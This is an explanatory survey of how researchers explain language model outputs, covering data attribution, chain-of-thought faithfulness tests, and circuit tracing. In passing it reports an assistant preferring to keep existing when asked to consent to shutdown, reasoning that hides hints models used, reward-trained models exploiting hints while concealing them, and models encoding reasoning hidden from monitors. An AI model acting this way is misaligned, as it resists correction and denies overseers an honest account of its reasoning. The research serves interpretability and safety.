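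In one of the outputs, an AI assistant that was asked to consent to being shut down replied that it would prefer to continue existing. For the smallest model, the 20 most influential passages all shared short strings of words with this exchange but had little else to do with it. For the largest model, the top 20 included a scene in which a spaceship's computer pleads with the crew to stay and another about a man nearly dying of thirst in a desert. A similar pattern appeared with a word problem about how many clips a girl had sold. One of the most influential passages for the smallest model was about a lawsuit over clips that should have held up an elevator, while the top passage for the largest was a worked trigonometry problem. When the same outputs were translated into Korean and Turkish, English passages had almost no influence on them in the smallest model but had more influence in the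 larger models.

Influence was spread over many passages. In the 22-billion-weight model, the top 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the output. An influence of 0.1 means that adding one more copy of a passage would raise the probability of the whole answer by about a tenth, and scores above 0.1 were rare in the largest model. Grosse and colleagues concluded that the outputs they examined did not come from memorizing a few texts. This spread of influence also limits what the counterfactual can show. If thousands of pages say that Austin is the capital of Texas, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, just as removing one place name from the prompt with both "Dallas" and "Texas" changed almost nothing.

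A passage generally had a noticeable influence only if the phrases related to the prompt came before those related to the answer. If so, pages that say "Austin is the capital of Texas" would do little to help a model complete "The capital of Texas is". Anyone could test this by training a model on facts stated in only one order.

The replies in these examples came from an assistant that was larger than the four models and had received further training. The scores therefore show which texts made such a reply more likely in the smaller models, not why the assistant gave it. Grosse and colleagues also excluded passages whose influence was concentrated in a few tokens, because these often looked irrelevant, but left open whether they were errors or real influences. Excluding them makes the remaining passages a more plausible explanation, but not necessarily a more faithful one.

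### Checking the scores by retraining

Because retraining would have taken too much computation, Grosse and colleagues checked their scores against direct solutions of the modified question, mostly in small networks. Li and colleagues tested the original question with 2,550 training runs. For each output, they ranked the 50 texts by predicted effect and by measured effect, and the average correlation between the two rankings was 0.40. That is clearly better than chance, but if the effects are roughly normally distributed, a ranking with this correlation identifies the more influential of two texts only about 64% of the time.

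A second test on the same small model compared predictions with the outputs of models retrained on random halves of the data. EK-FAC reached a correlation of 0.39, and LoRIF, the paper's own method, reached 0.34. Multiplying the two gradients without correcting for curvature reached only 0.06, so the inverse in the formula is worth computing.

LoRIF's advantage is speed. It compresses and stores the gradient of every training example, so it doesn't have to recompute them for each new output. Li and colleagues used it on a model with 70 billion weights and 3.8 million examples from fine-tuning, the later stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. After one long pass to compute and store the gradients, it scored all the examples for 1,000 outputs in about 14 minutes. Repeatedly retraining a model of that size was impractical, so they trained it for one more step on the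 top-ranked examples and checked whether the output became more likely. This tests whether the examples can push the model toward the output now, which is weaker evidence than showing that the output would have been different without them.

Anyone who can rerun the training can predict the effect of removing data much more accurately. In *MAGIC* (2025), Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom fixed the random choices made in training and computed the gradient of the final output with respect to the weight given to each example, through the whole training procedure. Their predictions were almost perfect, and they applied to one particular model rather than to the average behaviour of models trained in the same way, which is what earlier methods predicted. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), computing one such gradient takes about as much computation as a training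 run. The gradient can be used to predict the effect of any removal, but only on one output. A laboratory could do this for a serious failure of a small model, but not for every odd answer from a large one.

### Finding the source of an invented fact

Researchers can also test an attribution method by adding invented facts to the training data. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with four billion weights on such facts, including the value that a made-up function always returns. The model could have learned each fact only from the documents that stated it, so a good method should rank those documents first.

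When only one document stated each fact, EK-FAC ranked that document first 70% of the time. Its top 50 included only 45% of the relevant documents when 50 documents stated each fact. The score for TRAK, a faster method that compresses gradients by random projection, fell from about 90% to below 10%. Adding irrelevant documents worded like the test question reduced TRAK's score to almost zero. The methods therefore worked best on rare facts, which are a common source of errors.

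Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to the usual loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token. Its gradient shrinks as the model becomes confident:

gradient of −ln p = (1 − p) × gradient of −ln( p / (1 − p) )

If the model has learned a fact well enough to predict the key token with 99% confidence, that token's gradient is only a hundredth of what it would be with the loss on the right, and the gradients of less important words outweigh it. In one case, changing the loss moved the true source from 582nd of 1,000 to first. Scoring each document by only its ten most influential tokens further improved results on the invented facts.

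The improvement also appeared in a retraining test on a separate set of real facts. Yu and colleagues removed the documents that EK-FAC ranked highest and trained the model again. Its accuracy on these facts dropped by 30% with the original scores and by 46% with both changes. For TRAK, the new loss increased the drop from 8% to 40%. The original methods had missed many influential documents, so a low influence score is poor evidence that a document had no effect.

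### Matching text against the training data

BM25, a much simpler method, also did well on the invented facts. It is a standard search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. It worked because the function names were unique, so a plain text search may be the best first step when an output contains an unusual name or number.

OLMoTrace (2025) searches for exact matches in trillions of tokens of training text. As Barez and colleagues describe it, the tool uses an index that sorts every position in the training text alphabetically by the text that follows it, so it can look up a phrase as quickly as a word in a dictionary. For each word of the output, it finds the longest run of text that starts there and also occurs in the training data, then discards any run contained in a longer match. In a short biography of the singer Celine Dion,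 its matches included "Charlemagne, Quebec, Canada, Dion began".

A match shows only that the model could have copied the phrase. The phrase may occur in a thousand documents, and the model might have written it even if any one of them had been left out of its training data. Matches also do little to explain a translation or an argument that combines many sources. In Barez and colleagues' example of an English passage translated into Chinese, influence functions identified a training text of paired English and Chinese sentences on a different subject.

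Li and colleagues found that more relevant training examples can have less influence on a model's output. In OLMo-3-7B, an open model, they compared LoGRA, an older influence method, with a search for training examples that produced similar activations. A language model rated the similar examples more relevant to the outputs, at 2.83 out of 5 against 2.49 for LoGRA's. But one more training step on the similar examples raised the probability of the output only about a quarter as much as a step on LoGRA's. Influence methods can also rank odd examples highly. For a question about group theory, LoGRA's top example was a request for Wonder Woman's Amazon Prime password.

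*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) compared word matching with influence by retraining small models from scratch. Removing the examples chosen by its gradient method lowered the probability of the original output more than removing those chosen by BM25, the word-matching method. The comparison covered only four outputs, so it doesn't outweigh BM25's success with the invented facts. Word matching probably works better for specific facts, and influence for style and habits, which may share no words with their source.

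### Habits, memorized errors and mistakes in reasoning

Li and colleagues found what may be such a habit in OLMo-3-7B. They looked for fine-tuning examples that the similarity search had missed but that ranked first for many outputs. In one, a user asked for a monologue attacking LGBTQ+ people, presented as a neutral record of an alternate future. The response contained reasoning about whether this was safe, then a disclaimer, then the monologue. This example ranked first for outputs on quite different subjects, including the psychological effects of verbal abuse and a legal case about consumer protection.

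These training examples suggest that the model had learned to add a disclaimer and answer anyway. If so, this explanation predicts that the model will also comply with other harmful requests that are framed neutrally. Li and colleagues propose replacing such examples with refusals and testing the model again, which would also show whether the examples had caused the habit. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that attribution is distinctively useful for explanation, since the examples that mattered most in the past may not be the best ones to train on next.

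Memorized errors are a simpler case. If a model gives a wrong date that appears on one widely copied page, a text search can find the page, and retraining without the copies would show whether they caused the error. In *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) plan to use data attribution as a baseline for detecting memorized solutions to mathematics problems. But reading the influential examples doesn't always reveal what the model learned from them. Barez and colleagues describe experiments in which a model picked up another model's hidden bias by training on number sequences the other model had written. They also report that deleting some people's personal information from the training data can make a model memorize more of what remains.

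Attribution helps least when the training data is correct but the model misuses it, as when Gemma answered "Florida" for Tampa. The most influential pages would probably include many that correctly place Tampa in Florida, but no list of pages would show why the model stopped there instead of going on to Tallahassee. A list also would not show whether the model reached "Austin" through Texas or through a memorized link between Dallas and Austin, because pages that mention all three could score highly either way.

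## Asking the model for its reasons

A user can ask a model whether it used Texas as an intermediate step in reaching the answer "Austin." A chatbot will almost always reply fluently, but the value of the reply depends on when the model wrote it and what the reply describes.

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it writes "Dallas is in Texas" before answering "Austin". The model can use the word "Texas" when it computes the answer, so the chain may be part of what caused the answer. The chain may also have made no difference, if the model would have answered "Austin" whatever the chain contained.

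A justification requested after an answer can't have caused that answer. The model computes it as a second output from the question, the answer and the request for reasons. Another model that read the same conversation could write the same justification for an answer it never gave.

A model's report on an internal state, such as "I was already thinking of Texas when I read Dallas", is a claim about its activations that someone with access to them could check. Such a report could in principle be accurate, because attention lets the model draw on what it computed at earlier positions. But models learn mostly from text that people wrote or approved of, which includes many explanations of how to work out a state capital, and a model could produce such a report from those explanations alone.

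### Planting a cue

The usual way to check a chain of thought is the hint test. The tester asks a multiple-choice question and notes the answer, say B. The tester then asks the question again with an added cue that points to another option, such as a remark that an expert thinks the answer is C. If the model now answers C, the cue probably changed the answer, and the tester checks whether the chain of thought mentions this. The result is

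acknowledgment rate = switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the cue / all switched answers

Runs in which the model still answers B don't count, because the cue had no visible effect to explain. The test works because the tester already knows one true part of the explanation and can check whether the model's explanation includes it.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this design in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), some of their prompts attributed an answer to an authority figure, and others contained worked examples whose correct answers followed a positional pattern. These cues shifted the models' answers on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, but the chains of thought contained other reasons for the suggested answers and no mention of the cues.

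In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave six kinds of hint to two models trained to reason at length. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. Reasoning that omitted the hint was longer on average than reasoning that included it, so longer reasoning was not necessarily more complete. Chen and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, to train a model. When the model learned to exploit hints for reward, its reasoning acknowledged them less than 2% of the time.

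Young repeated the test with the same six kinds of hint on 12 models with public weights, most of them newer than those tested earlier. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each kind of hint. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 of the 35,856 runs that included one. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. Across all the models, the rate was higher for hints that appealed to the model's tendency to agree with people (53.9%) than for hints that invited it to stay consistent with an earlier answer (35.5%).

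The exact percentages are uncertain because they depend on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young found that three automated classifiers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 cases. For the hints about agreeing with people, two of the classifiers agreed barely more often than they would by chance. Differences in classification could explain a ten-point gap between two studies, but not the difference between 40% and 90%.

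Young asked each version of a question only once per model, at temperature zero and through a commercial service, so some of the switches may have come from server traffic rather than the hint. In those cases, omitting the hint from the reasoning was correct. Repeating each question with and without the hint would show how many switches to expect by chance.

In a keyword search, about 87.5% of the chains of thought acknowledged the hint, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. Young suggests that the models recognize the influence and then suppress it. A simpler possibility is that the answers are short summaries that leave out most of the reasoning, including the hint. In either case, someone who reads only the answer will usually miss the influence.

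What a model leaves out of its reasoning also depends on what the hint says. Young cites a test by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. Its reasoning acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier cases in which a model's reasoning included the sentence "I don't see any hints in this question" although the model had used the hint.

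Where the model finds the cue can also affect whether its reasoning mentions it. This is especially relevant to agents, which read web pages, files and the results of other programs. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) tested 15 models with cues that revealed someone's preference. It put each cue, with the same wording, in either the user's message or a tool's output, and also varied how directly the cue stated the preference. Both location and directness affected how often the reasoning mentioned the cue. Setting OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS to reason longer raised that rate in every condition but didn't eliminate the effect of either factor.

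A chain of thought that mentions a cue is therefore useful evidence about why the model gave its answer, but leaving the cue out is only weak evidence that it had no effect. A hospital investigating a model's mistake would have a harder task than these testers, who planted the cue themselves, because it wouldn't know which influence to look for.

### Drawing the rule a model gives

If a model states a general rule, people can test the rule by working out what it implies for other inputs. Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, did this with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026. They used 20 tasks in which every example was a point on a plane, described by two numbers, and the classes formed patterns such as circles, spirals and checkerboards.

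Garnelo and Czarnecki gave the model 60 labeled points and asked it to label a 20-by-20 grid of other points covering the same area, which produced a map of its predictions. They also asked the model for the rule it had used, and drew the boundary between the classes that the rule implied. They could then compare the map and the boundary with the pattern that had generated the data.

| Number of tasks | Predictions matched the data | Stated rule matched the data |
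|---|---|---|
| 6 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Largely | No |
| 10 | No | No |

The four tasks in the middle row are the clearest evidence of an unfaithful explanation. The model labeled most points correctly, but its stated rule would have put the boundary in the wrong place, so it can't have been following that rule. The ten tasks in the last row are harder to interpret, since the model's wrong rule might match its wrong predictions. Even in the six successful tasks, the model may have labeled the points by some other method and then described the pattern it saw.

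A comparison with ordinary statistical methods gave a better account of the model's predictions. Copying the label of the nearest labeled point reproduced 91.0% of them across the 20 tasks. The best match, a Gaussian process (a method that also gives nearby points similar labels), reproduced 91.6%. Most of the disagreements were near the boundaries between classes. The rule "it labels a point like its neighbors" predicts the model's labels for new points, including many of the wrong ones. The rule came from observing the model's behavior, without asking the model anything, and Garnelo and Czarnecki don't claim that it describes the model's internal computation.

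It also has a narrow range. On real datasets with more columns, none of 252 versions of standard methods matched more than 64.8% of the model's predictions.

### Which written steps change the answer

The hint test checks for omissions from a chain of thought. Researchers can also test whether the steps it does contain had any effect, and one way is resampling. The tester cuts the chain just before a step, has the model continue from there many times, and counts how often it reaches its original answer. The tester then repeats this with the step left in and compares the counts.

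effect of a step = P(original answer | text up to and including the step) − P(original answer | text before the step)

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan et al., 2025) uses a similar measure. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle et al., 2026) gives an example from a competition geometry problem. The model's chain of thought proposes checking the problem's setup for an error, and later proposes checking the coordinates of point A. The two steps sound equally useful, but the first had no effect on the probability of the final answer, while the second raised it from about 52% to about 94%. The second check had uncovered a wrong sign in A's coordinates.

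Du and colleagues used 50 continuations at each step. This is enough to detect a jump of 42 points, but not to reliably detect a change from 52% to 62%, where the margin of error on the difference would be about 19 points either way. They therefore looked for lasting changes in the probability over many steps, and called a step consequential if they were at least 95% sure that it had shifted the probability by more than ten points. The method takes a lot of computation, since a chain of 400 steps requires 20,000 continuations.

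Du and colleagues applied it to mathematics problems and small models from the Qwen3 family, with 1.7 to 8 billion weights. Few steps were consequential, and reading the chain was a poor way to find them. Language models asked to pick them out did better than a baseline that knew only how common such steps were, but fell far short of the best score possible given the noise in the measurements. Training a model for this task helped a lot when the final answer was wrong, and much less when it was right. The text may therefore be a better guide to where a mistake arose than to why a correct solution worked, though users often don't know whether a given chain contains a mistake or a correct solution.

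Models reached wrong answers in different ways. Qwen3 models have a thinking mode that makes them write much longer chains. Without it, about half of the wrong answers became likely through one sudden jump, and writing down the final answer was the kind of step that was most often consequential. Du and colleagues suggest that the smallest model often invented its wrong answer at the very end, so the reasoning before it explains little. With thinking mode on, 24% of the same model's wrong answers became likely suddenly and 59% became likely gradually, so that no single step accounts for the error.

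Thinking mode also raised the share of responses that were likely to end correctly from the first step onward to 61%, up from 24%. Du and colleagues conclude that the model has effectively solved more of these problems before it starts to write, but the measurement doesn't establish this. Every continuation from the first step contains a full chain of thought, so a high probability of a correct answer shows that the model reliably gets there by one route or another, not that it could have answered without writing anything. For the same reason, a step with no measured effect may still have contained something the model needed, if the model would otherwise have written an equivalent step.

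Testing whether a model needs its chain of thought requires changing the text. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut Claude models' chains short, added mistakes to them or reworded them, and found that the effect on the answers varied substantially between tasks. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also inserts errors, to test whether a wrong step constrains what the model writes next. Suppose a tester changes "7 × 8 = 56" in a chain to "7 × 8 = 54". If the rest of the solution uses 54, the model used the written number in its calculation. If the rest still uses 56, the model either corrected the error without mentioning it or never relied on the line.

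### Reports on internal states

A claim such as "I was thinking of Texas" is difficult to check because the tester needs independent evidence of what the activations represented. One solution is to add the pattern of activations associated with a known concept while the model runs, and then ask the model whether it detects anything unusual. If the concept appears nowhere in the conversation, the model can't identify it from the text alone. A control is still necessary because the added pattern might only make the model more likely to write the word for that concept.

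*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, published in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* in October 2025, presents evidence that language models can introspect on their internal states. If they can, their reports are not always just imitations of human explanations. But a model that can detect some of its states may still not report them reliably, and a user who asks about an ordinary answer has no deliberately planted internal state to check the reply against.

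A model's accurate report of its internal state may not explain its answer. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model could correctly report that "Texas" was active while it computed "Austin", even if a memorized link between Dallas and Austin produced the answer. Similarly, a model may be able to predict whether its answer will be correct without being able to identify what influenced that answer.

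### When the working has to be on the page

The best argument for relying on chains of thought comes from the structure of the network. Each of Gemma's 34 layers can use only what earlier layers have computed, so a calculation with too many successive steps will not fit into one pass. But if the model writes down an intermediate result, that result enters the first layer on the next pass and the calculation can continue. Some of the working therefore has to appear in the text when a problem is hard enough.

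The evidence fits this argument. Du and colleagues found that responses to problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, almost always contained at least one consequential step. Such steps were less common in responses to GSM8K, a set of school word problems. They also cite work by Emmons and colleagues and by Von Arx (both 2025), which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well.

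The hint tests examine chains of thought where they are least necessary, since a model can adopt an answer that an expert is said to favor without writing out any working. A model could leave every such hint out of its chain and still write down the essential steps of a long proof. Young also cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that a chain can be useful for monitoring without mirroring the computation exactly, as long as signs of dangerous behavior tend to show up in it. Because the chain comes before the answer, a monitor could stop an agent before it acts.

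Many failures come from shortcuts, though, and a shortcut takes little reasoning. In extreme cases, such as the classifier that recognized wolves by the snow behind them or a hospital model that followed a doctor's first guess, the model would not have to write anything down. The argument is therefore stronger for errors in long calculations than for undue influence. It also shows only that the reasoning must be in the text, not that people can read it. Roger and Greenblatt, whom Young cites, showed that models can encode reasoning in text that looks ordinary to a human reader.

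How hard a problem must be before a model needs to write out its working also depends on the model. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on December 3 that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He gave this as one reason for shifting his team's work toward present-day safety problems. Such a model can still write out its reasoning, but it needs to do so less often, so the argument from necessity applies to fewer of its answers.

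Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less monitorable than that of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well a reader of a model's text can detect what they are looking for. It differs from faithfulness because reasoning can be accurate in everything it includes and still omit a fact the monitor needs.

Changes to network architecture could further reduce the need for written reasoning. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report by The Information that Astra uses a technique called recurrent depth. Such a network passes its activations through the same layers several times before it produces a token, so it can do a longer calculation between written words.

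## Tracing the computation inside the model

When a model writes out less of its reasoning, people have to find more of it in the model's activations. The hard part is choosing units that mean something to a person, and then finding out how those units affect each other and the output.

### Why single neurons seemed unreadable

The neuron is the obvious unit to study. Each number output by the nonlinear function in a neuron layer is one neuron's activation, and the layer's second table of weights determines what that neuron adds to the vector. To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers collect the texts or pictures that activate it most and look for a common theme.

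Researchers often found no single concept that explained when a neuron responded. The most famous example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata recalls a 2023 study that rated how well a person could explain each neuron in a small language model. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14.

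Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of activations. For example, a network with two neurons could represent three concepts as evenly spaced directions, with "Texas" as (1, 0), "jazz" as (−0.5, 0.87) and "rain" as (−0.5, −0.87). To check for "Texas", a later layer multiplies the two activations by 1 and 0 and adds the results. This gives 1 for "Texas" and −0.5 for either of the other concepts, and the layer then sets negative results to zero. The scheme works well if the concepts rarely occur together. If "Texas" and "jazz" do, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the check for each concept gives only about 0.5 instead of 1. The first neuron's activation changes with all three concepts,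 so a researcher who studied that neuron alone would call it polysemantic.

Thousands of activations can represent far more concepts than there are neurons, because a high-dimensional space contains a huge number of directions that are almost at right angles. But polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, describes three other ways such neurons could arise. In one, the concepts have directions that are exactly at right angles but don't line up with single neurons.

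### Splitting activations into features

If each concept has its own direction, a second network can learn to find the directions. The most common kind is a sparse autoencoder, which takes a list of activations x, turns it into a much longer list of feature activations f, and uses these to rebuild x:

rebuilt x = sum over features i of f(i) × d(i)

Here d(i) is the direction of feature i, a list of numbers the same length as x. Training minimizes the squared difference between x and the rebuilt version, plus a penalty for active features. The penalty keeps few features active at a time, which makes each one more likely to stand for something a person can name.

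A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the network, but not how the model computed them. A transcoder has the same form, but it learns to estimate a neuron layer's output from its input, so it can replace the layer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the vector at one layer and can contribute to the estimated outputs of that neuron layer and all later ones. Their largest, for Claude 3.5 Haiku, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. Its estimates had an error of 21.7%. For a small 18-layer research model, they trained one with 10 million features and an error of about 11.5%.

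Letting features write to many layers makes explanations shorter. In the small model, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for transcoders that each covered a single layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the single-layer version produced a seven-step chain of only Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version merged into the first layer. The shorter explanation is easier to read, but it misdescribes the computation if the model really does build up "Copenhagen" over several layers.

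### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues first replaced all the neuron layers with the transcoder and left attention unchanged. They call the result a replacement model. For the small research model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of a varied set of prompts. The set included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher.

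A model that gives a different token from the original half the time can't explain much, so the researchers correct it for the one prompt under study. At every layer and position, they calculate the difference between the neurons' real output and the transcoder's estimate, and add it back as a fixed error term. They also freeze the rescaling of the vectors and the attention, so each position takes information from the others in the same proportions as in the original run. The corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original, but because the error terms guarantee this match, it isn't evidence that both models reach the output in the same way.

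Freezing makes the influence of one feature on another a simple multiplication:

edge from s to t = a(s) × w(s → t)

Here a(s) is the activation of the source feature, and w(s → t) is how much each unit of that activation adds to the target feature's input. The weight w includes every route from source to target that does not pass through another feature, including routes through the frozen attention. A feature's total input is the sum of its incoming edges. Its activation equals this total if the total is above a threshold, and is zero otherwise.

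Suppose a feature that makes the model say "Austin" has a threshold of 3 and these inputs (all the numbers are invented):

| Source | Activation | Weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" feature | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "Say a capital" feature | 3 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| "Dallas" feature | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Error term | | | 0.3 |

The edges add up to 4.5, so the feature's activation is 4.5. If each unit raises the score of "Austin" by 0.8, the feature adds 3.6 to that score. Without the "Texas" feature, the input would be 2.5, which is below the threshold, so the feature would add nothing, even though "Texas" supplied less than half of its input. The size of an edge, like a word's attribution, therefore doesn't show what would happen without it.

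Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. The researchers therefore estimate how much each feature influences the output along all paths, and prune the weakest features and edges. This typically cuts the number of nodes (features, tokens and error terms) by a factor of ten and loses 20% of the explained behavior. In one graph, for a prompt about an acronym, pruning from 236 nodes to 55 lowered the completeness score from 0.87 to 0.70, and pruning to 27 lowered it to 0.58.

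People then label the remaining features by reading texts that activate them, and group those that play the same role. Labeling is error-prone even for arithmetic, where the researchers could check a feature against every sum of two numbers below 100. They had labeled one feature "the sum ends in 5" from texts alone, but the check showed that it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9.

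The finished graph is a hypothesis about the original model, and the last step is to test it by intervening on that model. For 36 + 59, the graph showed one path that worked out the last digit and others that estimated the size of the sum. Suppressing the features for the 6 in 36 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 but kept the tens digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 in 59 should have given 92, from adding 6 to 6, but the model answered 91. The interventions confirmed the separate paths, but the graph did not predict the exact error.

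### The route through Texas

The graph that Lindsey and colleagues built for the Dallas prompt has two main branches. In one, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas". In the other, features for the word "capital" activate features that push the model to name a capital. Both branches activate features that promote the word "Austin", and they also raise its score directly. The feature labels are approximate. For instance, one of the "Texas" features responds to text about law and government in Texas, a detail that hardly matters for this prompt.

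Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left the "say a capital" features almost unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" features made the model give words that were not capitals. The two interventions address different foils for this prompt, as the first helps explain why the answer was "Austin" rather than "Sacramento" and the second why it was a capital at all.

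Lindsey and colleagues identified the features that stood for California by building a graph for the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model's answer changed to "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model derives the capital from a representation of the state. Replacing Texas with places that are not US states also worked in some cases, but required a stronger intervention.

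The graph also contains direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypass Texas, which look like a memorized link. The swap doesn't show how much these connections contributed to the original answer. In their tests, Lindsey and colleagues often pushed features well below zero instead of just switching them off, so the results show that the route through Texas can control the answer, but not how much it normally contributes.

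They also tried the method on medical questions. When the prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with pain under the ribs, a headache and high blood pressure, the model suggested asking about visual disturbances. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the prompt never mentioned it. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, a symptom of gallbladder problems, which it had also represented. For a man with swollen ankles and shortness of breath, the model suggested asking about chest pain, but the graph was much less clear. Lindsey and colleagues could not tell whether the model had compared possible diagnoses. A hospital would probably need an explanation most in unclear cases like this one.

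### Why the model invents facts about familiar names

Lindsey and colleagues also used the method to explain a failure. They wanted to know why Claude 3.5 Haiku answers some questions and declines similar ones. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answered "Basketball", but when asked about Michael Batkin, it replied that it could find no record of such a sports figure.

They found a group of "can't answer" features that were active by default when the model was talking with a user. Features for unfamiliar names strengthened them. A famous name such as Michael Jordan activates "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group and let the model reply. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features on the Batkin question, the model named an apparently random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed the same features on the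 Jordan question, it sometimes gave words such as "Hypothetical".

When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it said it could not confidently name one. Several "known entity" and "known answer" features were weakly active on the Karpathy question, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. The model probably recognized Karpathy's name and responded as if it also had the answer.

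That explanation suggests that the model will invent answers most often when a person's name is familiar but the requested fact is not. A user could test this prediction on hundreds of researchers of varying fame, which makes it more useful than an account of one false citation. Lindsey and colleagues did not run such a test, and some of their interventions gave unexpected results. For example, activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan question was not enough to make the model decline to answer. The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activations, which led the team to conclude that they had found only part of the mechanism.

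### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are the successful ones, and even in those, the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model computes.

Freezing attention causes many of the failures. A graph can show that information moved from one token to another, but not why. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph for the next word, "Sally", shows only that "Sally" appeared earlier, not that attention selected it because it had followed "Aunt" before. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature on the correct option but left out how the model determined that 1945 was correct.

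Error terms can also hide the computation. When a user asked for password-stealing software in scrambled capitals and misspelled words, the model refused, but the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to the request because almost all the nodes for the scrambled text were error terms. The transcoder had seen little text like this in training. Many failures happen on unusual inputs, where the method is most likely to leave the computation unexplained.

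The graphs show only active features, although an output may depend on a feature being inactive. In the Jordan and Karpathy cases, the "can't answer" features mattered because other features had suppressed them. The team found them by comparing questions about known and unknown people, which requires some idea of where to look. Features can also be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completed with "during" and found no single feature that was active on all of them. This makes it hard to tell whether two graphs show the same mechanism, and therefore hard to derive a general rule from separate explanations. Features found in one training run may also not reappear in another, which is another reason to test them.

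The effects of interventions on the original model agreed moderately well with the graphs. The researchers ranked pairs of features by how strongly the graphs indicated one would influence the other, then ablated the first feature in each pair to measure its actual effect on the second. The predicted and measured rankings had a correlation of 0.72. One layer after an intervention, the changes in the original model and in the corrected replacement had a directional similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The differences grew considerably over later layers.

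Lindsey and colleagues write that if their method found nothing wrong with a model, this would be only weak evidence that the model was safe, because there is a significant chance that the method would miss a problem.

### The return to neurons

Some of these problems come from replacing the neurons, which research suggests may often be unnecessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that earlier comparisons measured neurons at the wrong point, using the output of the whole neuron layer after the second table of weights has mixed the neurons together. When they instead used the activations before this mixing, the circuits were about a hundred times smaller. They also replaced integrated gradients with RelP, an attribution method that needs one backward pass instead of the ten they had used before.

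The experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, and unfinished sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", which should continue with "does", not "do". Each test set everything outside a circuit to its average activation and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained. About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice, and about 200 reproduced the preference almost perfectly. The circuits were as small as those made from sparse autoencoder features, but did not require training a second network.

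Arora and colleagues then repeated the Dallas experiment on a version of Llama trained for chat. Their method picked out 257 neurons, from which they chose 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude, including "Texas" and "say a capital". The researchers chose the neurons by hand after reading the descriptions, which makes the match less surprising. Some neurons also look out of place in their groups. One "Dallas" neuron responds mainly to Houston, and one "say Austin" neuron responds to words ending in "un". But when the researchers strengthened or suppressed each group, five of the six changed the model's top answer in the expected way.

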